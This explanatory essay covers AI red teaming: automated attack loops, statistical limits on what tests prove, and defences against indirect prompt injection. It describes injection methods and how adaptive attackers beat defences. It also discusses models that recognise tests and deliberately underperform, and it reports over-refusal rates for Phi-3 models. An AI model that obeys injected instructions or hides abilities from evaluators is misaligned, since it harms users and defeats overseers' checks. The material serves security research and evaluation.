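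A red team can also use the lag to put dates on its forecasts. Counting AISI's range of four to seven months from Mythos Preview in April, a team would expect an open-weight model to match it between August and November 2026. Whether that came true depends on the test. In Anthropic's trials, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, so the forecast would have been right almost at once. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos existed. A team making such a forecast would therefore have to name the test in advance.

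## Automated testing and what a test result proves

Software now runs many red team tests because people cannot write and read thousands of prompts for every product. A red team has to know what its tests measure. GLM-5.3, for example, nearly matched Mythos on one test of hacking ability but fell short of it on another.

### How the automated loop works

An automated attack usually involves three AI systems. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer against the tester's goal. The attacking model then uses the answer and score to write a new prompt. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the attacking model runs out of tries.

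Suppose testers want to know whether an email can make the email assistant forward the finance director's correspondence. In its first email, the attacking model orders the assistant to do it, and the assistant ignores the order. The attacking model then rewrites the email as a routine request from a colleague. This time the assistant looks up the correspondence but doesn't send it, so the judge gives a higher score, and the next version keeps the tone and changes only the request. A score with several levels is useful because it shows which failed attempts came closest to working.

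Automated attack methods differ in how they search for a better prompt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes several that need no access to the target's parameters. PAIR repeatedly refines a prompt based on the target's answers. TAP branches a prompt into several versions at each step and drops the weak ones. Crescendo starts a conversation with harmless questions and moves towards harmful ones in small steps, relying on the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said.

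### What PyRIT does

Microsoft built its earlier tool, Counterfit, for models such as classifiers, which return a label. A program can tell whether an attack on a classifier worked by checking whether the label changed. Attacks on GPT-4 were harder to check because it returned paragraphs, and deciding whether a paragraph would help someone commit fraud takes judgement. The same prompt could also produce a different paragraph next time, and an attack could take a whole conversation. Microsoft (2024) said that Counterfit "did not meet our needs" for generative AI because the threats and the principles behind them had changed, so the red team designed a new toolkit.

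Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, divide the toolkit into six components, which testers can combine in different ways.

| Component | What it does | Example with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Supply goals and starting prompts | Requests for private correspondence |
| Converters | Change the form of a prompt | The same request in Welsh, or as a picture of text |
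| Targets | Connect the toolkit to the system under test | The inbox that the assistant reads |
| Attack strategies | Run the loop and decide what to send next | A series of emails, each based on the last reply |
| Scorers | Judge the answers | A check for confidential details in the reply |
| Memory | Stores prompts, answers and scores | A record that lets testers repeat a successful attack |

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried the loop on the first four levels of a game in which the player tries to get a password from a chatbot. The game suits automation unusually well because a password is either right or wrong, while few of the harms a red team looks for are so easy to score.

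The main gain Microsoft reported was speed. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, Siva Kumar said that in one exercise on a Copilot, the team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers within hours instead of weeks. He did not say whether the prompts revealed anything that a few days of manual testing would have missed.

Microsoft (2025) has since built PyRIT into a service for customers who develop their own models and agents on its Foundry platform. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says PyRIT tests how a model behaves but does not itself run agents or operate their tools. So a tester could learn that an email assistant had agreed to forward a message without learning whether the message was sent.

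### Tests that engineers run themselves

RAMPART, an open-source tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, extends PyRIT by checking which tools an agent used and what changed as a result. It is for engineers who are still building a system, whereas PyRIT mainly helps security researchers attack a finished one.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that engineers write RAMPART tests in the same format as ordinary software tests and can run them whenever someone changes the agent. If the red team finds a planted email that makes an agent leak the inbox, the engineers can turn it into a permanent test. So far, RAMPART's most mature tests deal with indirect prompt injection.

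Because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, RAMPART can repeat a test and set a minimum pass rate. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That would be a poor standard if the failure were leaking email, though it might be acceptable if the failure were a clumsy summary. An agent that obeyed instructions planted in emails in 20% of runs would just meet the standard, and an attacker who sent five such emails would succeed at least once about 67% of the time if the attempts were independent. A short test can also pass an agent that falls below the standard. If the test requires eight safe runs out of ten, an agent that is safe only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing.

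Engineers also need to decide what to test. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a written description of how an agent should behave into tests. It first expands the description into a detailed list of permitted and forbidden behaviour, which people can edit. It then generates test cases from the list, runs them and records the agent's tool calls and answers. Finally, a language model scores each record and cites the rule and the step that led to its verdict.

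Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* compares ASSERT with another in-house method on five kinds of behaviour and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour, found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting, and separated stronger systems from weaker ones more than four times as well. The first two gains are modest, but the third may be more useful because a test that every system passes cannot help anyone choose between them.

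The tool also reports different kinds of failure separately. In Microsoft's example of a travel-planning agent, the same five scenarios produced a 60% rate of policy violations and a 40% rate of unnecessary refusals. An engineer who saw only a combined score might have made the agent stricter and increased the refusals.

### Models that specialise in attacking

OpenAI has gone further and trained a model, GPT‑Red, specifically to attack other models. *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes how it learned by playing against a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT‑Red for making a defender fail, for example by getting it to obey a planted instruction. It rewarded the defenders for resisting while still completing their original tasks, so they could not win by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find new attacks.

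OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on indirect prompt injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, much as Microsoft's red team had on a replica of the cloud model, and then used the attacks on the real machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

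OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a large improvement, but the model had trained against GPT-Red, and a different attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI says further training of this kind has revealed new threats that can break existing models. The company still uses human red teamers and outside testers.

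Dheekonda and two colleagues automate the tester's job instead. All three now work at the security company Dreadnode, and two of them, Dheekonda and Pearce, worked on Counterfit at Microsoft. A tester tells their agent what to look for in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, then runs the attack and analyses the results. The researchers say this reduces weeks of work to hours.

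In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout, the agent achieved an attack success rate of about 85% without any human-written code. The agent's developer ran the trial, which shows that an agent can assemble known attacks quickly. It does not show whether the agent would recognise a kind of failure that is missing from its catalogue.

### Where people are still needed

An automated loop tests only for harms that someone has specified. It might find a hundred ways to make the email assistant leak correspondence without revealing that the assistant drafts colder replies to people with foreign names. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore want people to decide which harms deserve attention, and Microsoft said when it released PyRIT that automation does not replace manual probing.

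Judge models are also less reliable on specialist subjects, and the automated attack loop can make this problem worse. The attacking model keeps whatever scores well, so it may get better at producing answers that sound convincing but are wrong, such as confident instructions for a toxin that would never work. If a chemist checks some of the answers early on, the team can avoid collecting thousands of false successes.

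Software can translate a prompt into Mongolian immediately, but someone who knows the language and culture still has to check the translation and judge the model's reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people to judge a model's replies to users in distress.

Microsoft compared ASSERT's judge models with human reviewers on more than ten kinds of behaviour. The models typically agreed with the reviewers 80 to 90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time, so human judgement is an imperfect standard too. This level of agreement is good enough for a first pass through a large set of answers. But Microsoft warns that judge models can be unreliable when a rule is subtle or highly specialised, which is when a red team most needs a correct verdict.

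### What 100 attempts can show

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, so 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of seeing at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, a tester who makes 100 attempts will miss it more than a third of the time. The tester would need 299 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

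In practice, the tester does not know the true rate, p, and has to reason backwards from the result. If all 100 attempts fail, the tester can ask how high p could be before such a result became implausible. A run of 100 failures has probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If the true rate were above 3%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

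*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. In a product that receives a million similar requests, that rate would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

Clean results are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. If a tester thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean answers reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability would fall only to about 44%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that it would take about 460,000 prompts to change the odds by a factor of ten.

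A benchmark may also contain less information than its size suggests, because groups of prompts often share a template. A model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in each group, they would carry roughly as much information as 153 independent prompts.

### When the attacker adapts

Neither the 63% nor the 3% holds against an attacker who adapts. Both calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts do not affect later ones. Someone who reads each answer before writing the next prompt violates both assumptions, and so does the automated loop. The hundredth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first because the attacker has learned from 99 failures, or no more likely if the attacker has only been varying a hopeless idea.

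The 3% limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, but an attacker looks for the prompts most likely to succeed. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 works every time and the others never do. A tester who tries 100 phrasings at random has about a 1% chance of finding it and will probably report no failures. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it on a forum.

Kaur's solution is to count a whole campaign as one attempt, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer. At 95% confidence, one failed campaign is compatible with a campaign success rate of up to 95%, and five independent failures with a rate of up to 45%. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about 100 failed campaigns, each started from scratch with a different operator or a fresh run of the software.

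A good red-teaming campaign can provide much more evidence than a single prompt. In Kaur's example, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a failed campaign would multiply the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if the unsafe model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of them and the safe model to 0.05%.

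How much a test result proves depends on the difference between the attack's success rates against safe and unsafe models. An attack that worked on 90% of both would have a high success rate, but its failure would not help a team tell which kind of model it had tested. To estimate the rate against unsafe models, a team can run the campaign on a model that it knows has the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

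### Two success rates that cannot be compared

The attack success rate has problems even when it isn't used to prove that a system is safe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons between these rates are meaningless. All six work at Microsoft, five of them at Microsoft Research.

One example is a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer attack had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31, and the newer attack's inventors concluded that it was more effective. But for each harmful request, they generated 392 answers with the newer attack, eight under each of 49 settings, and used the one that looked most harmful. They generated only one answer per request with the older attack.

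If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one. The 0.89 figure is how often the model fails at least once in hundreds of attempts, while 0.31 is how often it fails in a single attempt. The newer attack may still be better, but we can't tell by comparing these two figures.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repeated attempts could account for much of the jailbreak's apparent success.

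OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with humans raises the same question, because OpenAI does not say how many attempts each made per scenario. If GPT-Red made many more, that would be an advantage for a company that wants to find flaws, but it would not show that GPT-Red writes better attacks.

A high success rate can also come from a badly chosen set of prompts. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have a 100% success rate in this category, mostly for answering questions that it arguably should answer.

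### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with good prompts and equal numbers of attempts, errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured success rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not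 reveal the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

A team that knows the two error rates can correct the measured rate, m, to (m − f)/(t − f), which gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of each system's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and, where relevant, for each attack.

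When harmful answers are rare, most of the judge's flags may be false, as with the detector for altered models. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag about 21 answers per 1,000, about 20 of them harmless. Someone has to read the flagged answers before the red team reports a success rate or the product team starts on fixes.

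Red teaming is still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teamers often want an example of a failure and don't need to measure how common it is. The specially made video file that reached Microsoft's internal systems was enough to prove that the product had a flaw, even without a success rate.

### What a passed test says about dangerous abilities

If a model builds a working cyberattack during a test, the test proves that it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the worst behaviour found in a test is typically only a lower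 bound on the harm a model could do, and that current tests generally cannot rule out a particular harmful ability.

Kaur agrees that tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, but defends them as evidence of how often it gives harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, a company can reasonably say that its rate of harmful answers on similar prompts is probably below 0.57%. The company cannot say that no prompt would get a harmful answer. A model that can give harmful answers but rarely does will usually pass the test too, so passing barely distinguishes it from a model that cannot give them.

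Test results are harder to interpret if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. More tests of the same kind may then add little, because a single decision to hold back could affect all the results. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. Trying harder to elicit the ability would not expose such a model, but a more perceptive evaluator might.

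*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions several ways to bring the lower bound closer to the truth, including testing a version of the model without refusals, giving it tools, and making small changes to its parameters or internal activity. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that if a model is hiding an ability, adding random noise to its parameters should bring back the hidden answers. If so, a model's improvement at a task after slight damage would be a reason to suspect it of hiding an ability. But the Singapore document says that established methods still cannot estimate worst-case risks with high confidence.

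Kaur compares the situation with medicine. Early drug trials were often too small to detect rare side effects. In response to disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support companies' claims. Kaur thinks a few hundred prompts can be enough to test for common harms. For very rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur thinks companies may be unable to afford enough prompts, and should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging their benchmarks.

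This seems better than either dismissing passed tests or treating them as proof of safety. But somebody has to guess how rare a harm is before deciding whether a benchmark can measure it, and Kaur acknowledges that for weapons the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

### Testing for show

Critics can reasonably ask whether companies red team their products mainly to reassure people. A company can choose easy tests, stop when it likes the results and announce that its product has withstood thousands of attacks. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming a performance if nobody acts on the findings, and it can also be one if no finding could have delayed the release.

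The charge is hard to refute with what companies publish. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents explained how closely related the tests were.

Even exact numbers can mislead. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The model had generated five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not say how many of those were worse. Users would want to know that number because they receive individual answers. Microsoft's claim that Copilot Cowork had become more resistant to attack is even harder to assess because it came with no figures.

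Some tests have clearly led companies to change their products, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted only a reassuring announcement. OpenAI updated the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser after its automated red team found a new class of prompt injection. An early version of GPT-Red found another class, "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, whose success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's developers updated and isolated FFmpeg after the red team's attack with the video file.

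These examples show that red teaming is sometimes more than a performance, but companies choose which examples to publish. As a stronger safeguard, Kaur proposes that companies record before testing which harms they will look for, how rare a failure they want to be able to detect and which results would change their decision. Independent organisations would keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Kaur says reporting the results properly would mostly require data that laboratories already have.

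Such commitments suit tests that measure a known failure better than they suit open-ended red teaming, because nobody can specify in advance how to respond to a failure nobody has imagined. A company could still promise to record every serious unexpected failure and explain what it did about each one.

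## How findings are turned into defences

Microsoft's red team might find that a planted email can make an email assistant forward the finance director's emails to a stranger. Someone then has to decide how urgent the problem is, the product team has to change the assistant, and testers have to check that the change worked. Checking is easy for some flaws, but it is harder for indirect prompt injections like this one, because most repairs only make the attack less likely to succeed.

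### How serious is it?

Microsoft rates security flaws with a "bug bar", a table that gives a severity for each type of flaw. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), who included Siva Kumar, wrote a supplement to it for machine learning. Microsoft later published a classification for AI systems in general in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023).

In Microsoft's current version of the table, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops one level, to important. The planted email would be critical if the assistant forwarded the correspondence by itself, and important if the finance director had to click on a link. Staff treat the table as a guideline and also consider how easy the attack is.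 Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, for example, even though it needed one click.

The severity of an attack that extracts information depends on how sensitive the information is. Copying a confidential model is rated critical, while copying a public one is rated low. Working out that a confidential record was in the training data is rated moderate, and reconstructing the record is rated important.

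Getting a product to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, does not count as a vulnerability, although many of the red team's most damaging attacks on agents depended on learning how the system worked. If a tester reports only that the prompt was revealed, the report might be closed.

The bug bar has no severity levels for harmful content. A report of harmful content is either in scope or out of scope, depending on factors such as how detailed the model's answer is and how easily people could find the information elsewhere. An assistant that gives people with foreign names worse service and a chatbot that gives unpublished advice on nerve agents could both be in scope, so a product team needs some other way to decide which to fix first. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic is drafting a shared severity scale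 for jailbreaks with Microsoft and other companies, which might fill part of this gap.

### Repairing and retesting

The product team may need more than one repair, as it did for the outdated video component. For the planted email, the developers might add a detector, stop the assistant from forwarding mail outside the company, and require the user's approval for anything unusual.

To test these changes, testers need to repeat the email attack many times and try variants, as the Word worm that survived two of Microsoft's fixes suggests. Engineers can then keep the attack as a permanent RAMPART test. This guards against the flaw returning, for instance when the team switches to a new model, but not against an attack nobody has thought of.

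Little is public about how often findings get fixed. Microsoft's security response centre, which investigates problems reported by outside researchers or found in other ways, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases, according to Microsoft. The company classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm", and could not reproduce another 4.5%. That leaves at least 360 cases, but the breakdown does not show how many led to a fix or how long the fixes took.

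Microsoft says that "in multiple cases" the prompt injection behaviour people had reported in Copilot could no longer be reproduced. This does not show that anyone fixed it, since an attack can stop working when the model changes and start working again after the next change. Microsoft also does not appear to publish what share of its red team's findings are fixed. Publishing the share of serious findings that product teams fixed before release would be useful to customers and would not help attackers.

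### Rounds of attack and repair

The best-documented repairs are to Microsoft's Phi-3 language models, released in 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a five-stage "break-fix" cycle. Engineers assembled examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them, and used benchmarks to choose which versions to send to the red team. The red team attacked those versions, and the engineers used the weaknesses it found to decide what the next round of training should cover.

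The red team played two kinds of user. The typical user simply asks for harmful content, either in a single message or over several turns. GPT-4 conducted the multi-turn conversations through PyRIT. The more determined user disguises requests with encodings, copies jailbreaks from the internet or leads the model step by step towards the harmful request. Testers checked the automated scores by hand.

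After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to the red team's prompts. For example, a model that had given harmful answers to 40% of the prompts would now give them to 10%. The true improvement may be smaller, because Microsoft created some of the training examples in response to the red team's reports, so the training may have included requests like those in the test.

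The models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 model, tested similarly, did better than Phi-3-medium on both, refusing 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the safe ones, so some of Phi-3's unnecessary refusals were probably avoidable.

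Some weaknesses remained after the cycle. Testers could still get a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, to produce hate speech, fake news, and sexual and violent content through role-play over several turns.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) states that the red team spent two weeks testing Phi-4, the successor to Phi-3, and that further training addressed several of the risky behaviours the team found. The team also used gradients to create strings of characters that jailbroke Phi-3-medium, but these strings did not work on Phi-4. An attacker with access to Phi-4's parameters could still try to create new ones.

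In a more recent case, Microsoft relied more on safeguards around the model. The developers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in autumn 2025, first attacked the model without safeguards. They then switched on filters for prompts and images, checked what still got through, and added more detectors. They noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children that nobody had requested, so they made the child safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

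MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026, used the same safeguards. People reviewed more than 2,000 of its images and found what Microsoft calls a very small number that were potentially harmful. Microsoft doesn't give the exact number. A company can adjust filters without retraining the model, but they don't protect anyone who obtains the model without them.

### Marking text the model should not obey

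Filters and training also help against indirect prompt injection, but an injected instruction can look exactly like ordinary correspondence. One defence is to mark outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this.

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the outside text.
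- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words, so "Lunch is at noon" becomes "Lunch^is^at^noon".
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another form, such as base64.

In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

The researchers, all from Microsoft, tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack's success rate of about 60%. Datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so they recommend encoding only for stronger models.

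Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in its tests, spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. If so, the model has not learned which text to distrust, and an instruction that remains recognisable when broken up may still work. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking more by the style of a passage than by the tags around it.

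### Detecting an injection

Another approach is to detect the injection before the model acts on it. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial detector, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. It flags suspect text, and the product then has to block the text or respond in some other way. Its main difficulty is that ordinary emails are also full of instructions. The same sentence, such as "Please send Ana the figures by noon", could be a colleague's harmless request to the finance director or a stranger's attempt to make the assistant send the figures.

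TaskTracker, a technique from Microsoft researchers, looks at the model instead of the text. As *Get my drift?* (2024) explains, it records the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads, at two points. One recording, a, comes after the model has read only the user's task, and the other, b, after it has also read the outside text. The detector then applies a linear classifier, the same kind of calculation as in the spam filter, to the difference

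d = b − a

An email that gives the model a new task should shift the model's representation of its task in a direction the classifier has learned to recognise, while an email that only supplies facts to summarise should leave that representation largely unchanged. The exact wording should therefore matter less to this method than to Prompt Shields. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model online usually lacks.

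A product can also ask a second language model to judge whether a text contains an injection.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) compared these defences in a public contest organised largely by Microsoft researchers. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. They knew which defence was in use, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and faced no penalty for failing. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

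| Defence | Share of working attacks detected | Share of teams that got through | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Shields | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | – | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | – | 16.6% | – |

The detection rates come from running the detectors afterwards on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant use its email tool. The team success rates are for a task that required stealing a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The average numbers of attempts cover all four contest scenarios and leave out teams that never succeeded.

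The judge missed only about 150 of the 25,323 attacks, but almost a third of the teams beat it because they could keep trying until one email got through. A company therefore has to consider its most persistent attackers as well as the detection rate, which describes only what happens to a typical attack.

Disguising an attack also made it less effective. About 19% of the emails that the detectors caught had made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. This helps to explain why combining defences worked so well, since an instruction blunt enough to work despite spotlighting is easier for a detector to catch.

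In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody got past all of them combined when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. The attacks had also improved. Even the updated Prompt Shields caught fewer than half of this phase's successful attacks, while TaskTracker caught 99.8% when it ran on a newer model. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) likewise found that common defences failed in agents working over many steps and that reading a model's internal state was more robust.

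Detectors also flag legitimate messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues set theirs to raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of test texts. At a 5% rate, a mailbox that receives 100 legitimate emails a day would produce five false alarms, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

### Attackers who adapt

Published defences often look better than they are because their inventors tested them only on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, for most of which the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers repeatedly revised their attacks based on the results, using several automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

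Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors the researchers tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%. On a selection of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively solved every task.

Nasr and colleagues did not test Prompt Shields or TaskTracker. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when the target was a detector, its confidence score after each attempt. A criminal might have neither. However, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that much weaker attackers could also adapt. Their program rewrote each injection just six times, and its only feedback was how often each version had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every attack on the fixed list,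 but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

The results also depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% of the rewritten attacks got past PIGuard. Only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so a defence tested only on that model with those attacks would look excellent even if it did nothing.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. Attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user told the GPT-4o-mini agent exactly what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With a request like that, an attacker can write the injection as another item on the list, so it doesn't have to look like an instruction to the agent.

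He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent result, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained models against a simulated attacker that was rewarded for trying varied strategies. Each of six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed set of attacks helps little and that the attacks have to improve during training, so the two papers conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. Even an average of 3% is too high for an assistant that reads hundreds of strangers' emails a week and can send confidential files.

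### Limiting what an injection can do

Like Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft advises developers to plan for prompt injections that succeed. The company distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as spotlighting and detectors, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular outcome whatever the model does. For example, a malicious email cannot make an assistant leak payroll files that the assistant cannot open.

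A more flexible method is information-flow control, which Microsoft uses in a research system called FIDES. The software around the model tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that origin before any risky action. For example, a rule might let the email assistant send files only to addresses the user has supplied. An address from a stranger's email would fail the check however the email was worded.

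These defences did best in Ma and colleagues' tests, but some made the agents much less useful. CaMeL, the most effective overall, caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. When there was no attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven points, and attacks on them succeeded no more than 11% of the time for any type of request. Several of the researchers had also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

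The rule about addresses makes the assistant less useful because it will block some legitimate requests, such as when a user asks the assistant to send a file to everyone listed in a supplier's email. A company can loosen the rule, but an attacker may then be able to use the exception.

The guarantee also holds only if the rules are right and the software enforces them. One of the ReLeak attacks, for example, sent data out of an environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic. A red team has to attack the deterministic defences as well, though it can look for a specific hole in them instead of guessing which phrasings will work.

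### Making attacks cost more than they earn

Since no defence stops everything, Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow an aim from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. An attacker who makes n attempts spends nc and succeeds np times on average, so each success costs

nc / np = c/p

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%, the attacker needs an average of 100 attempts per success instead of 10. At $1 per attempt, the average cost of a success rises from $10 to $100, which would put off an attacker who expects to make $50 from each victim. An imperfect defence can therefore be well worth having. In the LLMail-Inject contest, teams that beat the LLM judge needed nearly six times as many attempts on average as teams that beat Prompt Shields.

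The calculation becomes less favourable for defenders when attempts get cheaper. If a person spends $5 worth of time on each attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $50. Suppose a new defence cuts the success rate to 1%, but the attacker starts using software that makes each attempt for 5 cents. A success now costs $5, a tenth of what it cost before the defence. Ma and colleagues' six rounds of automatic rewriting suggest that such attempts can be cheap.

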